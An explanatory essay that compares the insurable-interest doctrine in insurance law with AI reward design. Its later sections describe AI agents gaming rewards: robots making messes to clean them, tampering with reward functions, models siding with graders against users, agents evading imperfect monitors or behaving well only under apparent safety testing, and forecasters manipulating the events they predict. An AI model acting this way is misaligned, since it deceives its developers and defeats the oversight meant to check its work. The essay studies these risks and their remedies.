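John Burchard had insured his own life and paid two premiums. A third was overdue and he needed money for an operation, so he sold the policy to a Dr Grigsby for $100 and a promise to pay the premiums. After Burchard died, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911) that a person may assign a valid policy to somebody with no insurable interest. Otherwise a sick man who could no longer afford his premiums could not have sold an asset he had paid for.

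Holmes distinguished honest sales like this from cases in which a person insures his life so that a stranger can bet on it. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce. Burchard and the old people of Berks County had all insured their own lives and assigned the policies to others. The difference was whether they had agreed to the assignment before the policy began, and both parties to such an agreement had a reason to deny it. A long gap between taking out a policy and assigning it would suggest an honest sale, but a patient speculator could delay the assignment.

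Assignment at least requires the consent of the person whose life is insured, who can refuse to deal with anyone they distrust. In 2008 the Law Commissions tentatively proposed that consent should be enough to create an insurable interest. But consent offers less protection to people with few other choices, such as someone who needs the money to pay for a coffin.

### Burial money for children

English law did not generally recognise a parent's insurable interest in a child's life. In *Halford v Kymer* (1830), a father argued that he had lost the support his son might have given him in old age. The judge replied that the parish would have to maintain him anyway, so it made no difference to him who supported him.

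Many working families nevertheless insured their children through friendly societies, which were mutual clubs, to pay for funerals. Critics feared that parents would neglect or even kill children for the burial money, so Parliament capped the payment. Under the Friendly Societies Act 1875, the total from all societies could not exceed £6 for a child under five or £10 for one under ten. Without a limit on the total, a parent could have collected more by joining several clubs, much as Lord Eslington expected a shipowner to buy a second policy elsewhere.

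Like indemnity, the cap required no proof of wrongdoing, but a family that spent less than the payment on the burial could keep the difference. Britain still uses this approach. A parent can insure a child's life with a friendly society without an insurable interest, but if the child dies before age ten, the society pays no more than £800. The law is stricter with people who are paid to foster a child privately, and treats them as having no insurable interest in the child's life.

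### Killers who claimed the insurance

By the end of the century, courts in both countries had ruled that a killer could not collect insurance on the victim's life. In the United States, the main case was *New York Mutual Life Insurance Company v. Armstrong* (1886). John Armstrong had assigned a $10,000 policy on his own life to Benjamin Hunter, who then murdered him. The Supreme Court ruled that Hunter forfeited all his rights under the policy when he committed the murder, whatever his motives had been when he obtained it. It compared him to an owner who burned his own building and claimed on the insurance.

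The leading English case, *Cleaver v Mutual Reserve Fund Life Association* (1892), concerned James Maybrick, whose life was insured for £2,000 in favour of his wife, Florence. A jury had convicted her of poisoning him, and the Court of Appeal held that neither she nor anyone claiming through her could have the money. Under the Married Women's Property Act 1882, the policy created a trust for her, but the court would not carry it out, so the money went to Maybrick's estate. The ruling kept the killer from profiting, and because the insurer still had to pay, it gave insurers no reason to accuse widows.

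The rule also covers people who meet the requirement of an interest. A wife has an unlimited interest in her husband's life, so the 1774 act would never have stopped Florence Maybrick from insuring his life. But like the rule against arson, it applies only when somebody identifies the culprit. Killers were probably more likely to be identified than arsonists, because a body can retain traces of poison and coroners could hold inquests on suspicious deaths. Killers also faced a far heavier penalty, since a murderer could be hanged.

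### Is the requirement still useful?

Many lawyers now think the requirement of an insurable interest achieves very little. *Insurable interest* (Meggitt, 2015) concluded that it "serves no practical or legal purpose". The Law Commissions' 2008 discussion paper made a similar case for property insurance. Indemnity insurance pays only for the policyholder's own loss, so someone with no stake in a van or a warehouse has nothing to claim when it burns.

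The Commissions found the requirement almost as hard to defend for life insurance. People can easily assign their policies to others, so complete strangers often benefit from a death, but there was no sign that this had affected homicide rates. Murder for insurance is supposedly most likely between spouses, yet the law doesn't limit how much they can insure each other for. The Commissions thought the police and the laws that strip criminals of their gains did more to prevent such murders than the requirement did. Australia abolished the requirement for property insurance in 1984 and for life insurance in 1995.

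The insurance industry wanted to keep the rule. The Commissions consulted people in 2008 and found strong support for it as a guard against moral hazard and a boundary between insurance and gambling. Some people disliked the idea of an enemy insuring their lives, and the Commissions accepted that such a policy could be used as a threat. Franziska Arnold-Dwyer has since defended the rule in a book. According to its publisher, Routledge, she argues that the old justifications have gained new significance in global financial markets and since the liberalisation of gambling. Credit derivatives, for instance, can pay their holder when a borrower defaults even if the holder has lent that borrower nothing.

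Honour policies also weaken the argument that indemnity is enough. Indemnity excludes people with nothing to lose only if the insurer requires proof of loss, and marine underwriters kept waiving that proof for more than a century and a half after Parliament banned the practice. The Commissions noted that indemnity is a term of the contract, which the parties may be able to change or waive. An insurer that wants a gambler's premium could then agree not to require proof of loss, as underwriters did before 1745.

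Parliament has not settled the matter. The Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* page reports that those consulted in 2016 showed little demand for reform outside life insurance. The draft bill of June 2018 therefore covered only life insurance and related kinds, such as health and accident cover. The Commission has yet to make its final recommendations.

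## When does an AI agent gain by causing the event it is rewarded for?

The comparison with insurance applies to some rewards but not others, depending on what the reward is for. An insurer never wants the fire, but a developer usually wants the rewarded event, and it would be absurd to forbid a coding agent to write a working program.

### Results, remedies and forecasts

A working program is valuable to the developer however the agent produces it, whether from scratch or by adapting an old one, so there is no equivalent of arson. But she has to pay on evidence that the program works, and the agent can produce misleading evidence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot whose designer notices that more cleaning usually uses more bleach. If the designer rewards the robot for the bleach it uses, it can pour the bleach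 down the drain. This resembles Friedlander's inflated claim on his fire policy, since both make the payer believe in something that did not happen.

Other rewards are for fixing a problem, such as removing dirt or repairing a fault. The fix is valuable only if there is a problem, and the agent may be able to create one. Amodei and colleagues warned that a robot rewarded for cleaning up messes might make messes on purpose. This closely resembles arson. The robot removes real dirt, just as the bookseller's shop really burns, but in both cases the payer would have been better off if the mess or the fire had never happened.

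A developer can also reward an agent for a correct forecast. The developer may not care whether the event happens, but the agent gains if it can make its forecast come true.

A well-known example of a badly chosen reward for fixing a problem comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. A vacuum-cleaning robot is scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It gets the highest score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back out until the shift ends.

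Suppose the floor has ten squares with one unit of dirt on each. The robot vacuums one square a minute and takes two minutes to scatter a full load back over the floor. An honest robot scores 10 points and then stands idle for the remaining 470 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A robot that keeps scattering the dirt can clean the floor 40 times and score 400. It gains nothing by scattering the dirt after the last round, so a supervisor who checks at the end of the shift will find a clean floor.

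Russell and Norvig propose rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead, for example with one point for each clean square at each time step. If a time step is a minute, scattering the dirt then roughly halves the robot's score. But the designer then has to measure how clean the floor is. If her sensor counts the squares that look clean, the robot can throw a sheet over the whole floor in the first minute and earn full points from then on without cleaning.

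| What earns a point | Honest cleaning | Scattering and recleaning | Covering the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit of dirt vacuumed | 10 | 400 | 0 |
| Each square that looks clean, every minute | 4,755 | 2,415 | 4,800 |
| Each unit by which visible dirt fell over the shift | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Rewarding a result instead of a remedy, as in the last row, works like indemnity because the robot gains nothing from a mess it made itself. But it could still gain by bringing in extra dirt before the first measurement, much as an owner gains by overstating what his stock was worth before the fire.

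*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) creates the same problem in a simulation with four dirty cells, a bin and a supply of rugs. The sensor registers dirt as cleaned whether the robot vacuums it up or covers it with a rug. Vacuuming is more work because the robot must take each unit of dirt to the bin before collecting the next. A robot that receives only the sensor's score therefore has no reason to vacuum rather than use a rug.

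### Tracing the paths to the reward

A designer who relies on imagination to find such opportunities will miss some. Everitt and colleagues look for them with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what can affect what. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for a reward, and a circle for anything else that can vary. A solid arrow from one item to another means the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow runs into a square from something the agent knows when it makes that decision.

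In the grid where an agent earns reward by pushing diamonds into a goal area, the main path is

action → positions of the rocks and diamonds → reward

The agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows leading from one of its decisions to a reward. The path may include dotted arrows, because the agent can change what it will know later and so change its own later decisions. The positions of the diamonds lie on such a path, which is what the designer wants. To represent tampering, Everitt and colleagues add the settings of the reward function as a further item that can change. If the agent can reach them, the diagram gains a second path:

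action → settings of the reward function → reward

An agent tampers with the function's input when it alters the information the function receives. This needs a different defence, because locking the function's settings does not protect a camera that supplies that information.

A path is necessary for an incentive but does not guarantee one. If a reward function already gave the highest possible reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by altering it, although the arrow would still be there. Similarly, a diagram of the Edinburgh bookseller's policy has an arrow from the fire to the payment whether or not he is over-insured. The arrows have no amounts attached, so the diagram cannot show whether he would profit from the fire.

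The causal path from an agent's action to its reward can also run through a person. Ward, Everitt and colleagues drew the diagram for an agent whose reward comes from human ratings. A rater has to see what the agent did before judging it, so the agent's behaviour can affect the rater's mood and opinions, and so the rating. People may give a good rating to a summary that sounds credible but leaves out the main points. Ward and colleagues think it is unclear whether current systems manipulate anyone.

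The grid with rocks and diamonds has a version in which tampering is possible. Two extra squares hold the settings for diamonds and rocks, and each setting switches between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on its square. The reward is

*R*ₜ = *d* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *k* × (rocks in the goal area)

where *d* and *k* are the current settings. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are *d* = 1 and *k* = −1. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. An agent that leaves the correct settings alone can earn at most 1 point per step, by bringing in only the diamond. If it changes *k* to 1 and brings in everything, it earns 3 points per step, while the correct settings would have given it −1. An agent that maximises the reward it observes will therefore tamper.

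Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, trained agents in a similar grid, where the rules were words that an agent could push around. A standard agent quickly learned to earn more by changing the rule. It collected more reward than a differently designed agent that did not tamper, but far fewer diamonds. This is good evidence that ordinary training will find a way to tamper if one is easy to reach. It is weaker evidence about agents whose reward function sits on a protected computer, because the rule here was only a few squares away.

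### What does the agent have to lose?

The bookseller loses £600 of novels if his shop burns. The cleaning robot loses nothing when the floor gets dirty, except through its reward. An agent trained on reward alone has no stake beyond that reward, so it resembles a stranger with a wager policy more than an owner. V is zero, and planting a fault to repair it pays on average when

(1 − q)P > qF

where P is the reward for the repair, F is the penalty for planting the fault and q is the chance of detection. If a repair earns one point and the developer detects one planted fault in twenty, the penalty has to be more than 19 points.

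The developer can make F as large as she likes because an agent cannot run out of points, whereas an insurer cannot collect a large fine from a bankrupt bookseller. However, if her monitor sometimes mistakes an honest repair for a planted fault, a huge penalty will train the agent not to repair anything. The chance of detection may also fall. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analysed agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. More training can make such an agent better at evading the monitor.

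Few agents in use today learned from task rewards alone. Most run on a large language model, which developers first train to predict human writing. They then usually train it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, as well as to complete tasks. If this works, the agent behaves as though it would lose something by deceiving the user, which deters it as a stake would. An agent that would rather forgo a one-point reward than plant a fault would leave the program alone even if nobody was checking.

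Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how far a model does whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the program or person that scores its work. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that the grader rewarded a particular style of code and that the user preferred the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. They then measured how often each copy used the style, and subtracted one rate from the other:

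grader gap = (rate when the grader favours the style) − (rate when the user favours it)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader against the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls this sensitivity to the grader's supposed wishes reward-seeking. It also reports versions of the test that replace the user with the developer or with a fictional European regulation.

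Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as the run went on. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then could not finish its task without it. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's depended on this much less. Training on reward seems to have moved the model towards having no stake, even though it had started from human writing. But safety training is supposed to supply a stake, and the experiment cannot show how well it does so because the run left it out.

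Baum argues that an agent that can tell safety training apart from ordinary work can learn to respect the rules only when a situation looks like safety training. The developer would then find a stake whenever she tested for one, but the agent would lack it when it had something to gain. English life insurance had a similar weakness after the *Dalby* case, because a policyholder needed a stake when he took out the policy but not when the insured person died. Baum reasons from incentives and does not measure how often agents learn this.

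### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Comparing an agent with a policyholder assumes that the agent is trying to get the reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it need not be. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the agent led to it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot becomes more likely to notice rubbish, pick it up and bin it. The robot has not been rewarded for thinking about the button, so when it later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to seize the button. Turner pointed out that evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most people do not make leaving descendants their overriding aim.

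Turner's objection is a good reason not to expect every trained agent to calculate like the bookseller, but it is less reassuring about the cleaning robot. Suppose the robot spills some dirt by accident during training, cleans it up and earns extra points. Training will then strengthen the spilling along with the cleaning, so the robot can learn to tip out dirt without wanting reward. Unlike the bookseller, who can foresee the profit from his first fire, a robot that acts on habit has to earn points from an accidental spill before it can learn to make more.

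One reply, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that simple training can produce an agent that pursues reward. It describes an agent that stays with one option and switches after five failures. The agent could be following a habit, but it would behave the same way if it were estimating the chance that the payoffs had changed and switching once the other option had the higher expected reward. A training method that doesn't involve planning can therefore create an agent that plans, and an observer who sees the agent only in familiar situations may be unable to tell whether it is planning or following a habit.

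Turner has since conceded that language models learn what reward is from human writing before anyone begins to reward them, so thoughts about reward are present early and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than in 2022, but still expects that ordinary training will not by itself produce an agent that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task when it can't have both.

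The o3 results are evidence against the view that models only have habits. The two copies changed how they wrote code after reading about what the grader would reward, even though they had received no reward for that style. But nobody offered them a choice between doing a task and seizing the reward, so the results don't contradict Turner's prediction. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that caring about reward itself is one of several similar motives that training might produce, and that the others carry different risks.

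Evidence also suggests that promising an agent a reward does little once its training is over. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested two language models on 60 tasks, in 240 runs, and found that adding incentives to the instructions had no detectable effect on success. If the incentives made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 62 per cent of the time. An agent's reward seems to work mainly by shaping the agent during training, whereas a policy changes the bookseller's behaviour as soon as he reads it.

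### Is reward hacking inevitable?

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmström and Milgrom's theory of the salesman to AI. They assume that good work has several qualities, that the developer's evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. They conclude that any such agent will neglect the qualities the evaluation leaves out, whichever training method its developer uses.

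In their model, the developer values each quality *i* at *w*ᵢ, and her evaluation rewards the measured ones at *r*ᵢ. The agent divides its effort as if it gave a measured quality the weight

λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ

and an unmeasured quality only (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ. The number λ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher the more the agent follows the evaluation instead of the developer's real aims. Unmeasured qualities always lose some weight relative to measured ones, so the agent gives them less effort than the developer would like.

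Suppose a developer values speed and readability equally but measures only speed. Let every value and reward equal 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the hours spent on it. The agent has 100 hours, and the developer wants it to spend 50 on each. With λ at 0.5, the agent spends 80 hours on speed and 20 on readability, which makes the program worth about 5 per cent less to her than an even split would. The loss is only about 0.1 per cent with λ at 0.1, and it rises to 23 per cent with λ at 0.9.

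The proof does not establish how large λ is, so the neglect may be inevitable but too small to matter. λ would be 1 for an agent with no stake beyond its reward, which would ignore readability completely. Wang and Huang's theorem excludes by assumption an agent that fully shared the developer's aims, for which λ would be 0. The result therefore depends, like the no-stake argument, on how much the agent cares about anything apart from its score.

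A single overall score can measure several qualities, though Wang and Huang also assume that it measures only one, however carefully someone designs it. If the score were simply speed plus readability, an agent that maximised it would spend 50 hours on each, exactly as the developer wants. A score distorts the agent's effort when it gives qualities the wrong weight or leaves them out.

This also weakens their argument that hacking must get worse as agents gain tools. They argue that because tools can interact in pairs, the number of things to check grows faster than the number of tools. If every pair interacts, ten tools create 55 things to check and a hundred create 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of them with ten tools and 10 per cent with a hundred. But a test of the finished work can reveal a bad interaction between two tools even if nobody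 tested that pair, so coverage need not fall nearly so fast, although some faults will not show in the finished work.

In the model, the agent's total effort is also the same whatever the reward, so the developer could remove nearly all the distortion by making the rewards tiny. But Holmström and Milgrom's salesman would work less hard for tiny rewards, and a developer who relies on reward to teach an agent its skills cannot do without it.

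Neglect alone also falls short of hacking under the stricter definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), under which a reward is hackable only if the agent can earn more of it by doing something the designer likes less. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its designer, who rewards it only for the attic. The robot earns more by cleaning only the attic than by cleaning only the other two rooms, but she would prefer the other two. If the attic is worth 3 to her and the others 1 each, this can't happen, because the other two rooms together are worth less than the attic. The robot may still neglect them, as Wang and Huang predict, but it can never increase its reward by making her worse off.

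Wang and Huang's theorem does not cover the robot that tips out dirt, because effort in their model can only improve a quality. It does not cover tampering either. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start working to make its output harder to evaluate, but say they have not proved this. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) also blames imperfect measures for cheating by AI agents, but thinks developers could reduce it by using simpler measures that are harder to game and by confining models to well-defined work. This is compatible with the theorem, since a narrower task has fewer qualities to leave unmeasured.

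### Have agents created problems in order to solve them?

There appears to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of an AI agent creating a problem to earn a reward for solving it. The closest published examples each lack some part of this behavior.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, asked two small language models to repeatedly find and fix faults in short programs. The models saw each program's current version but not its history. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and made one small fix at a time, a round of fixing broke a correct program 29 per cent of the time and repaired an incorrect one 6 per cent of the time. Some runs ended in a loop, with the model adding and removing the same changes. An agent that earned a point for every fix would score very well in such a loop. These models received no reward for fixes, so they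 did the damage by mistake.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent for repeatedly trying to fix a program and testing it again. Another language model judges whether the agent has done so. The agent can mislead the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. This is a false claim, like billing for a repair that never took place, but the agent doesn't cause a new problem.

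Developers have also rewarded an agent for planting bugs. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a method in which one agent inserts bugs into software and a second agent learns by repairing them. The first agent gets the highest reward when the second succeeds only occasionally. The developers wanted the bugs as exercises, so nobody is deceived, but the method would be a poor way to train an agent that is later rewarded for repairs.

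*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. Its categories include reward hacking, with 217 reports, and tampering with tests, with 45, but there is no category for agents that create the problems they are meant to solve. Any such cases could be among the 1,555 reports under "other misalignment".

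The lack of cases may have more to do with how developers reward agents than with how agents behave. In training, a coding agent usually works on a program with faults someone else chose and is rewarded if the tests pass at the end, so it gains nothing by planting another fault. An agent that maintained the same program for months and was rewarded for each fault it fixed would have more reason to plant them. Any fault it planted would look like an ordinary mistake.

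## Can an agent be paid for predicting an event it can influence?

Someone has to decide how to reward an agent's forecasts, and the usual formulas assume that the agent has no influence over the events it predicts. This assumption matters even for an agent that only states probabilities, though such an agent may look safer than one that repairs programs. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the word "oracle" for an AI whose developers let it do nothing except answer questions.

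### How to pay for an honest forecast

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a warehouse is to burn this year, and pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability he gave to whatever happened. If he believes the chance of a fire is 60 per cent, he does best to say 100 per cent. He then collects 60 per cent of the full payment on average, compared with 52 per cent if he tells the truth.

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if the forecaster can never expect more than he gets by stating his true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. One strictly proper rule is the quadratic rule:

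score = 2 × (probability given to what happened) − (sum of the squares of all the probabilities given)

A forecast of an 80 per cent chance of fire scores 0.92 if the warehouse burns and −0.28 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80 per cent expects to score 0.68 on average with that forecast. One who believes the chance is 50 per cent expects only 0.32 from it, but he would score 0.5 whatever happens if he forecast 50 per cent. In general, forecasting *p* when he believes *b* lowers his expected score by 2(*p* − *b*)².

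The honest forecaster's average score is *b*² + (1 − *b*)², which is lowest at 50 per cent and reaches 1 when the outcome is certain. If he believes the chance of a fire is 50 per cent, he can double his average score by forecasting a fire with certainty and then burning the warehouse. At £1,000 a point, that earns him an extra £500 on average. He has no stake in the building, so he resembles the holder of a wager policy, except that he would gain just as much by forecasting no fire and making one impossible.

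The temptation is smaller when the event is already unlikely. If the chance of a fire is 2 per cent, an honest forecast scores 0.96 on average, and making the fire either certain or impossible would earn the forecaster only another £39. These rules assume that neither the forecaster nor the person paying him can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly as early as 1956, in a passage quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025).

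### Giving the forecaster a stake

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (2009), Shi, Conitzer and Guo worried that a market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on whether it would release a product might encourage sabotage. They worked out which proper scoring rules never reward an act that harms the payer.

The warehouse shows how such a rule can work. Under the quadratic rule, someone who has forecast a certain fire receives two points more if the building burns than if it survives. The insurer can cancel this by adding two points to every score when there is no fire. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so honesty remains the best policy. For a forecaster who believes the chance is 50 per cent, the average scores are:

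| What he does | Quadratic rule | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an honest forecast of 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Burns the warehouse and forecasts 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Makes a fire impossible and forecasts 0% | 1 | 3 |

The bonus gives him a stake in the warehouse, and it works even if nobody could prove arson. But the insurer has to know which outcome it prefers. That is easy for a fire but much harder for a forecast of next year's economy, where the payer would have to compare many possible outcomes. Shi and colleagues extended their analysis to payers who are uncertain about their own preferences.

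A rule of this kind can also be expensive, because with *n* forecasters the payer may have to pay roughly *n* times as much in the worst case. Without the rule, she can ask people to revise a shared forecast in turn, and pay each the score of his version minus the score of the previous one. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many people take part. But anyone who raised the estimated chance of a fire would then profit if one occurred, so he would need his own bonus.

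*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a worker and a manager who predict when the worker will finish a task. Suppose the task is equally likely to take two days or six, and they lose points equal to the square of their error in days. If they predict four days, they lose four points either way. If they predict six days and the worker idles until then whenever he finishes early, they lose nothing.

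The remedy is to make every extra day costly, whatever the forecast. If no task can last more than ten days, one suitable rule is

score = 2*xf* − *f*² − 20*x*

where *x* is the number of days taken and *f* the forecast. An honest forecast of four days now averages −64, while predicting six and idling scores −84. (The company can add a constant to keep the payments positive.) Bacon and colleagues assume, however, that the worker cannot report an unfinished task as finished. A coding agent that could fake completion would do very well under this rule.

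A forecaster can influence an event he doesn't control by giving advice. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes an expert who recommends a plan and predicts its result. If the best plan has ten equally likely outcomes, an honest forecast scores 0.1 under the quadratic rule. A forecast for a plan that is certain to end badly scores 1, so he recommends that plan. The paper proves that a rule that avoids this incentive must in effect give or sell him shares in the payer's project. If the payer offers shares at a range of prices, he buys until the price exceeds what he thinks a share is worth, which reveals his estimate of the plan's expected value.

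This is hard for the payer, who must be able to put a value on every outcome. She also learns little beyond the expected value of the plan's results, because paying the expert to reveal anything else about them would distort his advice. If there are several experts, she must not let any of them bet against the project.

### When the announcement changes the event

A newspaper that predicts a bank run can cause one, because its readers may withdraw their money. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe such cases with a function *f*. If the forecaster announces a probability *p*, the event then has the probability *f*(*p*). They count a forecast as honest if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it. In their example, the chance of a bank run is

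*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

The three honest forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under the quadratic rule, 10 and 90 per cent both score 0.82 on average, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. The rule pays him most, for an average score of 0.89, if he announces that a run is certain. That forecast is false, because it raises the probability of a run only to 94.6 per cent, but it helps to ruin the bank.

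Under fairly mild assumptions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-paid forecast is almost never honest. Even if raising a forecast by ten percentage points makes the event only two points more likely, the best-paid forecast under the quadratic rule can be off by as much as ten points. In their simulations of 948 cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was equivalent to moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

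If the question has only two answers and the payer knows a limit on the forecaster's influence, a better scoring rule can bring the best-paid forecast as close to honesty as she likes. But any such rule pays vastly more for accuracy at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an expert who might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, and the error she must tolerate grows with the forecaster's influence. Even when a rule secures near-honesty, the forecaster may still choose the honest forecast that causes the run.

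A developer can instead train an AI forecaster to treat the public's reaction as fixed. After each announcement, training moves the forecast towards what happened, without rewarding the AI for influencing the outcome. This leads to honest forecasts in many settings, and the AI does not choose among them to improve its score. But it may settle on a bad one. In the bank example, a forecast that starts above 60 per cent rises to 90, and one that starts below 60 falls to 10.

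*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a model of this kind and constructs simple rules that remove the reward for manipulation. A payer who relies on audits must be able to carry them out, and so faces some of the difficulty insurers had with suspicious fires.

### Competing forecasters

A payer can also ask what would happen under each plan she might adopt. If a forecast affects events only by influencing which plan she chooses, a forecast about one plan cannot change what would happen under that plan. But the forecaster can now try to steer her choice.

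Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a payer uses a forecaster's predictions to choose between two plans. Plan A succeeds 50 per cent of the time and plan B 25 per cent. If the forecaster reports both chances truthfully, the payer chooses A and the forecaster scores 0.5 under the quadratic rule. If he reports a 20 per cent chance for A and the true 25 per cent for B, the payer chooses B and he scores 0.625 on average. Nobody finds out that he lied about A, because the payer never tries it.

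Hudson proposes paying at least two forecasters, each of whom receives his own score minus the average score of the others. For each plan, the payer uses the most optimistic forecast. If one forecaster understates the prospects of plan A and his rival tells the truth, she still chooses A, and the rival gains 0.18 points while the liar loses the same amount. A forecaster gains nothing by steering her towards a more predictable plan, because that would raise both forecasters' scores equally. Unlike shares, this method does not require the payer to put a value on every outcome. Hudson proves that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition lets her reliably find the best plan.

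*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) finds a related limit. A decision-maker cannot reliably reward a single forecaster for picking out the details that matter to her decision unless she can fully specify how she decides.

Hudson tested competition in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the user towards actions that were easy to predict. Their forecasts about all the actions together became less accurate, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, both the forecasts and the user's results kept improving. This is evidence that an AI forecaster can learn to influence what it predicts, but Hudson deliberately let the training reward that influence. Ordinary training on past events would not reward it directly, though developers might still select for it by keeping whichever model scored best in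 use.

The proofs assume that the forecasters know the same things. A forecaster who knows more than his rival about plan B has a reason to steer the payer towards it, because he can win there. In Hudson's simulation, forecasters who disagreed somewhat did not become dishonest, but the simulated world was very simple.

Competition is also dangerous if a forecaster can act in secret. Suppose two forecasters both think a warehouse has a 2 per cent chance of burning. If one of them burns it and forecasts a certain fire, he beats his rival by 1.92 points. A lone forecaster would gain only 0.04 points by doing the same. Hudson's scheme deals with influence over the payer's decision and does not protect against arson.

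### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer. For each question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic judge then waits for the event, compares it with the answer and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle's reward is zero, and the system shuts the oracle down before anyone sees the answer.

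The oracle cannot know in advance whether its answer will be erased before anyone reads it, so it has a reason to answer every question well. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is therefore a forecast of what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

An event may turn out differently when people read a forecast of it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody saw a forecast earned 7.8 when people saw a forecast of 6, but a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when nobody read its forecasts but remained substantial when people did.

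A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if no one received its prediction, which can be an advantage when the prediction is meant as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because someone acts on them. A counterfactual oracle would tell a bank's managers how likely a run was if they received no warning. It would be less useful to someone who needed to know how depositors would react if the prediction were announced.

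The design relies on a judge that the oracle cannot manipulate, and on questions that the judge can settle by itself. If the developers ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be willing to run the trial even when the answer is erased before they see it. They must also not put the same question to another oracle, because the first might then predict the effects of the second one's answer. The oracle must have no way to affect the world except through its answers. If it could start a fire that it had forecast, it would have a reason to do so even if the forecast were erased.

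### Traders who can change the result

Prediction markets pay people for forecasts on a large scale. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 30 cents suggests that traders think the event has about a 30 per cent chance. As with a wager policy, the buyer needs no stake in the event. Someone who can secretly cause the event can buy at 30 cents and collect $1, at the seller's expense.

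On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly results call by reciting "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), these words were part of an $84,000 market on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people had bet on what speakers would say during the call. Armstrong did not falsify anything, but he decided who won, whether or not he had bet himself. A language model that drafted his closing remarks could also have decided who won.

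A few extra words did little harm, but traders can also bet on disasters. In *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, Paddison (2026) reported experts' warnings that such bets could lead to disaster. A person who starts a wildfire to win a bet may be harder to catch than the Edinburgh bookseller, because no ownership or insurance policy connects him to the land.

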